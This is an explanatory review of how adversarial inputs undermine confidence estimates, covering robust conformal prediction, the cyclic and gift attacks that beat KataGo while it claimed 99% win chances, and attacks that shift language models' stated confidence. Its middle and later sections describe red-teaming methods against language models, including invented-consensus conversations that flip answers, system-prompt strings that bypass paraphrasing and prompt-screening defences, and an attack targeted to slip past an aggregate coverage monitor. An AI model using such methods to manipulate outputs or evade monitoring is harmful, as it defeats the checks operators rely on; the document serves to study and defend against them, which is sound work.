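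The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) needs only one noisy copy. It sets a higher coverage target on unaltered images, so that coverage is still 90% after the worst possible drop. For R = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5), or 96.3%. The sets were about as large as the counting method's with 64 to 128 copies. Processing 5,000 ImageNet images with a large model took under three minutes, compared with nearly six hours for the counting method with 128 copies.

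This guarantee is somewhat weaker. It holds on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. The set for the same image also varies more from one run to the next.

Zargarbashi and colleagues warn against judging these methods by average set size alone. Suppose there are 1,000 possible labels. One method gives a single label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest, while another always gives 100. The second method has the smaller average, but its sets are never very useful.

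They also applied the method to street scenes, where the model marks the area in which pedestrians might be, aiming to miss no more than 15% of the pedestrian pixels on average. The marked area covered 19% of the image without protection against attacks and 25% with protection against changes of size up to 0.06. Pedestrians took up 1.6% of the image, so most of the excess area was present even without protection.

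The same group's latest method goes back to certifying single labels. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report that ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs per image could certify 70% of ImageNet images at R = 0.14. They replace most of those runs with a test that takes little compute and approves or rejects each answer. The evaluator uses held-out images to set the test's strictness so that, on average, it approves an attack-altered answer at most 5% of the time. The test approved 56% of images, and the total fell to 51 runs per image.

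However, this guarantee is an average over all inputs, so the wrong approvals could all fall in one small class of inputs.

### What small changes leave out

These guarantees mostly cover small changes to an input, but red teams often find failures that don't come from small changes. For example, an X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung differs more than slightly from an X-ray with a drain. Smoothing also proves only that an answer is stable, not that it is right, and the guarantee gets stronger as the classifier's confidence rises, even when the answer is wrong. If a classifier gives an untreated collapse an average score of 0.99 for "no pneumothorax", then with σ = 0.5 that wrong answer is provably stable up to R = 1.16.

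In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) show how an attack on language models can avoid these limits. They set thresholds for four open models on multiple-choice questions, using the scores each model gave when it answered alone. When they added an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. The questions did not change, so a limit on changes to them would not have helped.

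Some systems act alone when the set contains one answer and ask a person when it contains more. Hu and Su looked at questions on which the invented conversation had changed the model's answer from right to wrong. For the largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-32B, 71% of the sets for these questions contained only the wrong answer, so such a system would have acted on it without asking anyone. For the four smaller models combined, the figure was 12%.

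Larger sets are safer but less useful. A second way of building the sets seemed to withstand the attack, but only because they almost always contained nearly all four options. Raising the target to 95% helped the combined system somewhat. Under attack, its average set grew from 2.4 to 3.3 of the four options, and the share of questions on which it acted alone fell from 9.2% to 2.6%. *Robust Conformal Consensus*, a 2026 paper on using language models as graders, similarly criticizes the 2022 method for often producing sets that are too large.

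Those who prefer worst-case guarantees can reply that an average means little once an adversary picks the inputs. Hu and Su's results support this too. In one test, the attacker first asked the system ordinary questions to see where it was least confident, then attacked only that tenth of the questions, without needing to know any of the right answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so someone monitoring the overall figure could easily have missed the attack.

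This is a good argument against relying on averages, but it also applies to some of the guarantees. Conformal sets with 90% coverage contain the correct label for 90% of images from the usual source, on average. The worst ECE of Emde and colleagues is an average over a fixed test set. Both guarantees protect against someone who alters the images, but not against someone who can also choose which images to send. The limits on each individual score still hold when an attacker chooses the images, but they show only how far the score can move.

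Other methods don't assume the attacker's changes are small. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for sequential predictions that reaches its target coverage even if an adversary chooses the data. It adjusts as the right answers come in, so it suits forecasting better than a clinic that may never learn them. It can still fail often at the start of a new attack. For network security, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) proposes scoring a representation of the traffic that the attacker's changes don't affect. This requires knowing in advance what the attacker can change.

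Worst-case bounds are therefore most useful when the main threat is small alterations to ordinary inputs. When a red team has found a weak class of inputs, a separate conformal threshold for that class is probably more useful. Gendler and colleagues suggest combining their method with one that aims for equal coverage across groups. A threshold for 90% coverage needs at least nine held-out cases from the class, and one for 99% needs at least 99. With fewer cases, the prediction set must include every label to keep the guarantee.

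## KataGo's near-certain win estimates in lost positions

An opponent in a board game can attack a model without altering its input, by playing legal moves that lead to positions that rarely came up in its training. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, repeatedly lost this way to a weak opponent while estimating its own chance of winning at above 99%.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

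### Where the win estimate comes from

The main outputs of KataGo's neural network for each position are a probability for every possible next move and a value estimate, which is the predicted chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations and combines the network's estimates for the positions it reaches. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

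KataGo's value estimate is a confidence score for the result of a game. The network learns it by training to predict who won games that KataGo played against itself. An estimate of 99% therefore means, at best, that KataGo would win 99 of 100 such games against a copy of itself. The estimate could be perfectly calibrated in those games and still be useless against someone who plays differently.

People had good reasons to trust KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that the 2022 network they tested played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when its search used more than 128 visits. The network had trained on about 57 million games. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo to analyse their games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they found. Researchers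 still rely on KataGo's outputs. For example, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses its predictions of who will own each point to measure the tension in a position.

### An opponent that loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

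A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attack got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. KataGo played 250 games and won only three (1.2%), but after its last move in every game it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. That gives a Brier score of about 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. The adversary's network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, and it won 98.8%. Neural networks can therefore judge such positions well if they have trained on them.

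A rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result stopped this attack, and the adversary lost all 1,600 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and the new adversary learned the cyclic attack.

In a cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. Even a fairly inexperienced human could often save the ring. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information around the ring without marking where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and treat the ring as very safe.

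The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, but it was a poor player in general. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about novice level, and a novice on the research team also beat it. The team's Go expert learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot.

### What the estimate did during the games

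KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the adversary captured the ring.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. This was reasonable, because the adversary had opened badly and a strong human in KataGo's place would also have had a large advantage. KataGo could still have saved its ring until move 189, after which the game was lost.

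The estimate was therefore wrong in two ways. Before move 189, KataGo was ahead, but 99% was a bad forecast because KataGo was not going to find the saving move. After move 189, the estimate was also wrong about who was ahead. In a sample of 25 other games, KataGo's last chance to win came, on average, about six moves before the capture. Since the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, it probably stayed near 99% for several moves in positions that were already lost.

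Wang and colleagues also measured the estimate's prediction loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual result. A 99% estimate for the eventual winner has a loss of 0.01, a 50% estimate 0.69, and a 99% estimate for the eventual loser 4.6. In the games KataGo lost to the adversary, the average prediction loss was higher for most of the game than when KataGo played against itself, and came close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. This is consistent with the estimate collapsing just before the capture, because play can continue long afterwards. In the game described above, another 109 moves followed move 189.

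More search improved KataGo's judgement. The team's expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 5,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of them. With 50,000 visits it did so in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

The adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. In games against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came about eight moves before the capture, and the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. That much search takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits. It chose a losing move in all five. A 99% estimate is better evidence after a long search than after a short one, but it can still be badly wrong.

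### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games began in the middle of a cyclic attack. He chose the starting positions by hand and added contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. He left the other training games unchanged to preserve KataGo's strength in normal play.

The repair seemed to work, because the original adversary won 0 of 50 games against a May 2023 network when KataGo used only 32 visits. The adversary's true win rate could still have been as high as about 6%, and more importantly, those games tested only an old attack. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it then won 47% of 400 games against the same May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits, it won 17.5% of 40 games. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

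The extra training made the adversary worse against the unrepaired network, cutting its win rate from 97% to 56%. An attacker's success against one version of a system may therefore be weak evidence about another version. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found something similar for other agents trained by trial and error. It tested six defences against 432 versions of a learned attack, and the versions that were strongest against one defence were mostly not the strongest against another.

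*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on later KataGo networks. The table shows its results alongside the earlier ones.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic attack after further training | 4,096 | 47% |
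| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Second retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift attack | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't need a ring, KataGo gives away two stones in a situation where it needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. The attack is much less effective when KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

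Wu added positions from the gift attack and the second retrained cyclic attack to the training games in February 2024, and by May both attacks had almost stopped working. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network, using less than 1% of the computing power that had gone into that network. The resulting attack, which gets KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring, won 75% of games.

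### Nine rounds of training and a different architecture

KataGo may just have trained on too few attacks. To test this, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training, starting from the unrepaired 2022 network. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were against itself.

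After each round, KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against, as long as it had at least 16 visits. But the adversary from the ninth round, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Another adversary was trained without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final version. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the repairs made KataGo harder to attack when it searched more.

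All of these adversaries used rings, but the rings differed in details such as their size and the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, yet what KataGo learned about one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to others.

The training also made KataGo about 107 Elo points weaker in ordinary play. The original network won 66% of games against the repaired one, though both were still far stronger than any human.

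Another possible cause was the type of network. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so they combined information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans but lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. With 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

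In one position with a ring of stones, Black was winning, but KataGo's average estimate of White's chance of winning was 79.9% with 512 visits. Swapping a single stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7%. With the ring intact, increasing the search to 2,048 visits lowered it to 6.5%, so a longer search was enough to correct the estimate in this position.

These results rule out convolutional networks as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may not explore positions that neither side has a reason to create. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

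### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's training has continued since these tests. Its training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and KataGo released transformer-based networks that summer. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that it has switched to the strongest of these and now misreads complicated fights less often.

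A stronger KataGo network may still be vulnerable to a new attack. The ratings on KataGo's site come from games between KataGo networks, which may inflate them slightly, according to the site. A weakness that all the networks shared but none exploited would not affect the ratings.

The newest official KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't measure how the 2026 networks would do. The switch to transformers is only weak evidence of safety, because their own transformer was also vulnerable. But that transformer had trained without KataGo's special starting positions, so the newer networks may well be more robust.

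### What should have happened to the 99%

KataGo's 99% estimates should hardly have changed for ordinary games, because large rings are very rare in normal play. Suppose that one in 1,000 ordinary positions with a 99% estimate contains a badly misjudged ring, and that KataGo's true chance of winning from there is 5%. If the estimate is right everywhere else, the average chance of winning across all these positions is 98.9%. Lowering every 99% estimate by more than a fraction of a percentage point would make KataGo less accurate for nearly everyone who uses it.

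This assumes that the opponent isn't trying the attack. If a share q of opponents use the original attack against the unrepaired network at 4,096 visits, and KataGo's estimate reaches 99% in all the games, its actual chance of winning is roughly

(1 − q) × 0.99 + q × 0.027

This is 98.0% with one attacker in 100 opponents and 89.4% with one in ten. The opponent's moves also give some information about q. The cyclic adversary plays badly from the start, which raises KataGo's estimate, but a very odd opening should also make an attack seem more likely.

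Deeper analysis can overturn a high KataGo estimate even in an ordinary position, with no attack involved. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most openings considered draws on the small 9-by-9 board were still considered draws after deeper analysis, but the evaluations of some other variations changed greatly.

Once Wang and colleagues reported the attack, positions with rings needed a separate win estimate. For the 2022 network playing against the original adversary, that estimate was about 3%. Temperature scaling could not have lowered KataGo's estimate that far. Using 3% for every ring would also be wrong, because some rings are safe and most opponents don't know how to attack them. An evaluator would have to collect many positions with rings, determine who should win each one, and fit a correction that accounts for liberties and surrounding stones.

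Software can recognise a closed ring, but a strict detector would overlook the rings with one stone missing, some of which KataGo also misjudged. Wang and colleagues found a few sets of values in one of KataGo's later layers that changed sharply when they broke a ring by altering a single stone. Training on cyclic positions changed the same values, so they may be a useful sign that the win estimate is unreliable.

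Correcting the displayed win percentage would help someone who uses KataGo to study a game, but it would not keep KataGo from losing its ring of stones. KataGo uses its value estimates to choose moves, so preventing the loss would require also correcting the estimates used in its search, or changing the network itself.

A repair justifies restoring the old confidence only where new tests support it. For the May 2024 network, positions like those from the gift attack and the second retrained cyclic attack could reasonably get high estimates again, since those attacks now won almost no games. But KataGo won only 25% of games against the third retrained attack at 4,096 visits, so saying "KataGo now handles cyclic attacks" would have been badly misleading about the new adversary, though true of the old ones. Anyone publishing a figure should therefore name the network, the number of visits and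 the attacks used in the test, and say whether anyone trained an attacker against that version.

Some evidence suggests that repairs could eventually succeed. KataGo learned to resist each known attack with relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. Wang and colleagues also found that attacking a repaired network took more computing power for each gain in win rate, and thought that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing power to be practical. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to find varied attacks, so that KataGo can train on many more of them.

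For untested kinds of position, there is no measured win rate to replace the 99%. The gift attack showed that KataGo had at least one serious weakness unrelated to rings, after a year of repairs aimed at rings. Estimating how many more remain is a separate problem. Lowering every 99% estimate to, say, 90% as a precaution would make it too low for most ordinary positions and leave it far too high for positions like those in the gift attack.

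It would be more honest to keep the 99% and describe it as a forecast for positions like those in KataGo's own games. When a position looks unusual, a user can run a longer search or ask a strong player. A longer search would probably expose a gift attack, but KataGo still got five positions wrong after a billion visits, so the user may want to ask the player as well.

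## The confidence percentages that language models state

A language model's stated confidence, unlike KataGo's win estimate, is only text the model writes when someone asks for a percentage, and the number depends a good deal on how they ask.

### Ways of asking

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu compared four ways of getting a percentage:

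- The model gives an answer and a percentage straight away, such as "B, 80%".
- The model writes out its reasoning first and gives the answer and percentage at the end.
- The model splits the problem into steps, gives a percentage for each step, and then gives an overall percentage.
- The model answers the question several times, with reasoning. The evaluator takes the most common answer and averages all the percentages.

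Different ways of asking a model for its confidence can give very different numbers. On medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of 94% when asked directly, 96% after reasoning, and 63% when it rated each step. Averaging confidence across samples can also let a vote for one answer raise the score of another. If three samples say B at 80%, B at 90% and A at 95%, the result is B at 88%, although the two samples that chose B average 85%.

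*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) points out that many commercial models don't provide their internal probabilities. Stated confidence is mainly useful for these models. An evaluator can also estimate the probabilities by asking the same question ten times and counting the answers, but Claude 2's stated confidence was consistently better calibrated than this estimate.

A model can state its confidence in words instead of a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a range of ten percentage points.

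A model's stated confidence also depends on when it is asked and whose answer it seems to be rating. According to *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence is usually a little better calibrated if the model gives it after answering, especially in mathematics. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when the answers seemed to come from the user, but up to 60% when they seemed to be the models' own.

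### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu, who had also worked on the calibration attacks against image classifiers, tested whether small changes to a question could lower the confidence percentage a model states. They used 200 questions each from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medicine) and StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning), and mainly tested GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. Automated searches tried synonyms, typos and small rearrangements, and kept the changes that lowered confidence without altering the wording too much.

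Most of the drops in confidence were modest. Substituting synonyms lowered confidence by 5.8 percentage points on average across all models, datasets and ways of asking. An attack that replaced, swapped or removed words lowered it by 7.6 points. That attack had no effect on more than half the questions and lowered confidence on the rest by 17.6 points on average.

Confidence was most vulnerable to attack when the model rated each step. For GPT-3.5 on StrategyQA, the word-level attack lowered average confidence from 85.5% to 66.9%. Typos lowered it more in the same setting, by an average of 35.8 points on the 84.5% of questions where confidence fell, or about 30 points over all the questions.

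The attacks often changed the answers as well. The word-level attack changed 42% of the answers that had been right and 74% of those that had been wrong. Some of the lost confidence may therefore have been justified, because a model should be less sure when it switches to a wrong answer or when a missing word makes the question harder to understand. But in further tests, Obadinma and Zhu found that the loss of confidence did not depend strongly on whether the answer changed.

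Attackers can also add a string of words to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, without changing the question. One such string lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 29.5 points in the worst case and by 10.3 on average, but lowered GPT-3.5's by 1.6 on average. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) shows that stated confidence can also guide an attacker's search for wrong answers, much as output probabilities do.

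The opposite failure, in which stated confidence barely changes when it should fall, may be more worrying. When Obadinma and Zhu used film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause errors, accuracy fell but stated confidence dropped by 5% at most. As they deleted words from questions one by one, the answers changed more and more often, but average confidence changed by less than 15% even with most of a question gone. Scores that change so little can't be a very good guide to whether an answer is right.

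### Why the defences mostly failed

The researchers tried to protect Llama-3-8B against a more natural-sounding version of the added text. One defence paraphrases the prompt, and another, SmoothLLM, makes several randomly altered copies of it and combines the model's responses to them. Both are meant to disrupt the attacker's exact wording.

Stated confidence also depends on the wording of harmless prompts. Paraphrasing raised average confidence on StrategyQA by 24.8 points without any attack. On medical questions with the attack present, confidence after paraphrasing was 34.5 points below its original level. With the same direct way of asking, the attack alone lowered confidence by no more than 14 points on any of the three collections.

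They also tried two filters, one that looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability and a general tool for screening prompts. In most cases, both let most of the attacked prompts through, probably because the added text read like ordinary language.

### Newer models

These models are now old. Even in the original study, the attacks had less effect on larger models, lowering the confidence of GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B by 4 to 7 points on average. The closest check on models from 2026 is *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), in which Meyer, Rossi and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions.

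The confidence percentages the models gave with their answers were quite good. The AUC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher percentage than a wrong one, was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Sonnet. But each model gave fewer than ten wrong answers, so these figures are rough.

Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, such as by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, the score crossed 0.8, so a system that acts on answers above 0.8 would have treated them differently because of the prompt alone. These were ordinary rewordings, and a deliberate search for harmful wording would probably find larger shifts.

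Asking the same question several times is not a reliable alternative. DeepSeek repeated the same wrong answer in all three additional samples for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight. An evaluator can also easily mistake a faulty answer key for overconfidence. DeepSeek's accuracy appeared to be 86% until the researchers corrected the scoring, which raised it to 91%.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of 11 models and ten ways of estimating confidence, found that most methods gave steady scores when the prompt changed but kept its meaning. This is broadly consistent with the attack results, because an attacker searches for the unusual wording that does change the score. The more serious problem was that most methods' scores changed too little when the answer was replaced with one that had a different meaning.

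Confidence scores can do well on the usual measures even if they ignore the answer being scored. Xia and colleagues simulated a method that bases its scores only on each question's actual difficulty. It had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.83, yet it would give "Paris" and "Lyon" the same score as answers to the same question.

*Geometric Parrots* (2026) found that three identical assertions could make image-reading models abandon a right answer while their stated confidence stayed about the same. Under one kind of pressure, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average stated confidence fell from 0.982 to 0.978, though only 918 of 1,658 cases had usable scores. No model's average moved by more than 0.079 under any kind of pressure. Asking a model for its confidence may also make it easier to persuade, as it did in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset in *Vulnerability of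 LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026).

### Adding wrong options

People tend to become less overconfident when they consider other possible answers. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested whether this also holds for nine language models by listing the right answer with three plausible wrong ones (distractors). The table shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

| Model | Accuracy without options | Accuracy with options | ECE without options | ECE with options |
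|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |

Most of this large improvement in calibration seems to come from the questions being easier. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For GPT-4o-mini, that sum is about 0.83 without the answer options and 0.79 with them. The model was nearly as confident with the options as without them, but its accuracy rose by 39 points because the right answer was now listed.

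On the easier TriviaQA questions, the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 90% to 95.6%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the model's confidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model with 95.6% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 4.4 points on average. At least 3.9 of the 8.3 points of ECE must have come from scores that were too low.

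A developer usually can't use this method directly, because putting the right answer on the list requires knowing it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) has the model make up the alternatives instead. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B about each alternative separately, its confidences often added up to more than 1, which can't be right if only one answer is correct. The total tended to be higher when the model's original answer was wrong. If a model gives 0.9 to its own answer and 0.6 to an alternative, dividing by the total lowers the first score to 0.6. If it gives the alternative 0.1, the first score stays at 0.9. This correction can therefore lower doubtful scores more than others without anyone knowing the right answer.

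### A general drop and a selective one

Suppose a red team finds that a model answers only 60% of requests for academic citations correctly, and that these requests make up 10% of its questions. The model answers 98% of its other questions correctly and always states 98% confidence. Once told about the weakness, it might lower its confidence only for citations, or it might become more cautious about everything.

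| Reaction | Score for citations | Score for other questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.056 |
| Small general drop | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.055 |
| Large general drop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.075 |
| Drop for citations only | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.042 |

Only the selective drop in confidence helps much. The small general drop makes the model almost perfectly calibrated on average but hardly improves the Brier score. The large general drop is worse than doing nothing, and still leaves the model 20 points too confident about citations.

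An evaluator can tell whether confidence fell mainly on citations or on all questions by measuring the change separately for citations and for other questions. If nobody recorded which questions involved citations, the AUC offers partial evidence. It stays the same when every score falls by the same amount and rises when mainly the scores of wrong answers fall.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The models were reluctant to abandon their first answers, but they gave much more weight to advice that disagreed with them than to advice that agreed. A model may therefore ignore a mild warning and overreact to a blunt one.

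### Learning from failures in the conversation

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models become more realistic after seeing their own failures. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it didn't. The results of earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, and the researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. They ran 512 sequences.

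All the models remained overconfident, even after failing about half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half the offers, so its profit rose. However, its AUC did not improve, which means it got no better at predicting which tasks it would fail.

A model can earn more by being more cautious because its old scores already contained some information. If it accepts every offer, it earns nothing on average. If it accepts only the half it is most confident about, and 60% of those succeed, it earns 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4), or $0.10 per offer, without ranking the tasks any better. For most models, the AUC rose only slightly over the nine contracts, and for several smaller models it fell.

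Models didn't reliably become less overconfident as they worked on a task, either. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for their confidence after each step of 499 software repairs. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

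Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, gave models a longer record of their mistakes. Each model first answered 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and received points that depended on its stated confidence c:

- for a right answer, 30 × log₂(4c)
- for a wrong answer, 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

An answer given with 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among the four options, scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer gains 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer gains only 60 points, but a wrong one loses 187. As with the Brier score, the best strategy is to state the true chance of being right.

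The researchers then put the whole record in the prompt, including each answer with its stated confidence and score, and a running note on whether the model was overconfident. They tested four models on trivia, academic questions and school mathematics. The table shows the effect of the record alone.

| Model | ECE without record | ECE with record | AUC without record | AUC with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
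| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.565 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.558 | 0.651 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.721 | 0.692 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.720 | 0.684 |

The record lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) a little for every model. The two worst-calibrated models also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the other two got worse at it.

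Asking the models to reason in writing helped much more. Without the record, reasoning cut the average ECE from 0.311 to 0.166, mostly because accuracy rose from 63.5% to 77.8%, closer to the stated confidence. Adding the record to the reasoning lowered the ECE further, to 0.130, but the AUC fell slightly, from 0.692 to 0.677. This looks more like a general drop in confidence than a selective one.

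Fang and colleagues wanted the lesson to carry over from misconceptions to other subjects, which makes sense for a model that is overconfident about nearly everything. After a red team finds a weakness, the same effect could be a drawback, because a record full of failed citation requests might also lower the model's confidence in arithmetic. Including successes on other kinds of question in the record might prevent this, but Fang and colleagues did not test it.

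### Getting a selective drop

Training seems to produce selective changes in confidence more reliably than a record in the prompt does. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent, a model that acts over many steps, for confidence that matched the final result of its task. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after training, a model gave low confidence to most of its remaining errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

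Instructions can also improve a model's confidence estimates. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration of the methods tested. A developer who knows that a model is weak on a certain kind of task could make the instruction more specific, for example by telling the model to check its citations for invented authors and titles.

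For some weaknesses, it may be better to supply the information the model is missing than to revise its confidence scores. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions in which a common word had a new, unstated meaning. Nothing in the questions indicated that the usual meaning was wrong. On these questions, the stated confidence of DeepSeek V4 Flash had an AUC of 0.463, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.617 over all the questions. In a test of another system, Jev, confidence was good at identifying errors once the researchers supplied the definition. The definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so better calibration may not be the only reason for this result.

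A developer who adds a warning about citations to the system prompt should test it on new citation requests and on ordinary questions, with and without the warning. The developer should word the request for a percentage identically each time, since rewording alone can move the scores by several points. It is also best to collect the scores during the real task. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that, in a game with hidden information, asking a model about isolated positions overstated its performance in actual play by 28.4 points in one role and 41.2 in another.

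## Safety filters on adversarial prompts

Many chatbot services use a second language model, called a guard model, to check conversations for harmful content. It labels a user's prompt or the chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, and the service blocks anything labeled unsafe. The service therefore acts on the guard model's scores without anyone reading them.

### From a probability to a decision

A guard model generates its verdict as text, so its confidence score has to come from the probabilities of the words it could have generated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax to the raw outputs for only the two verdict words. If the raw outputs are 2 for "unsafe" and 4 for "safe", the unsafe score (the probability of "unsafe") is 0.12, so the label is "safe" with a confidence score of 0.88.

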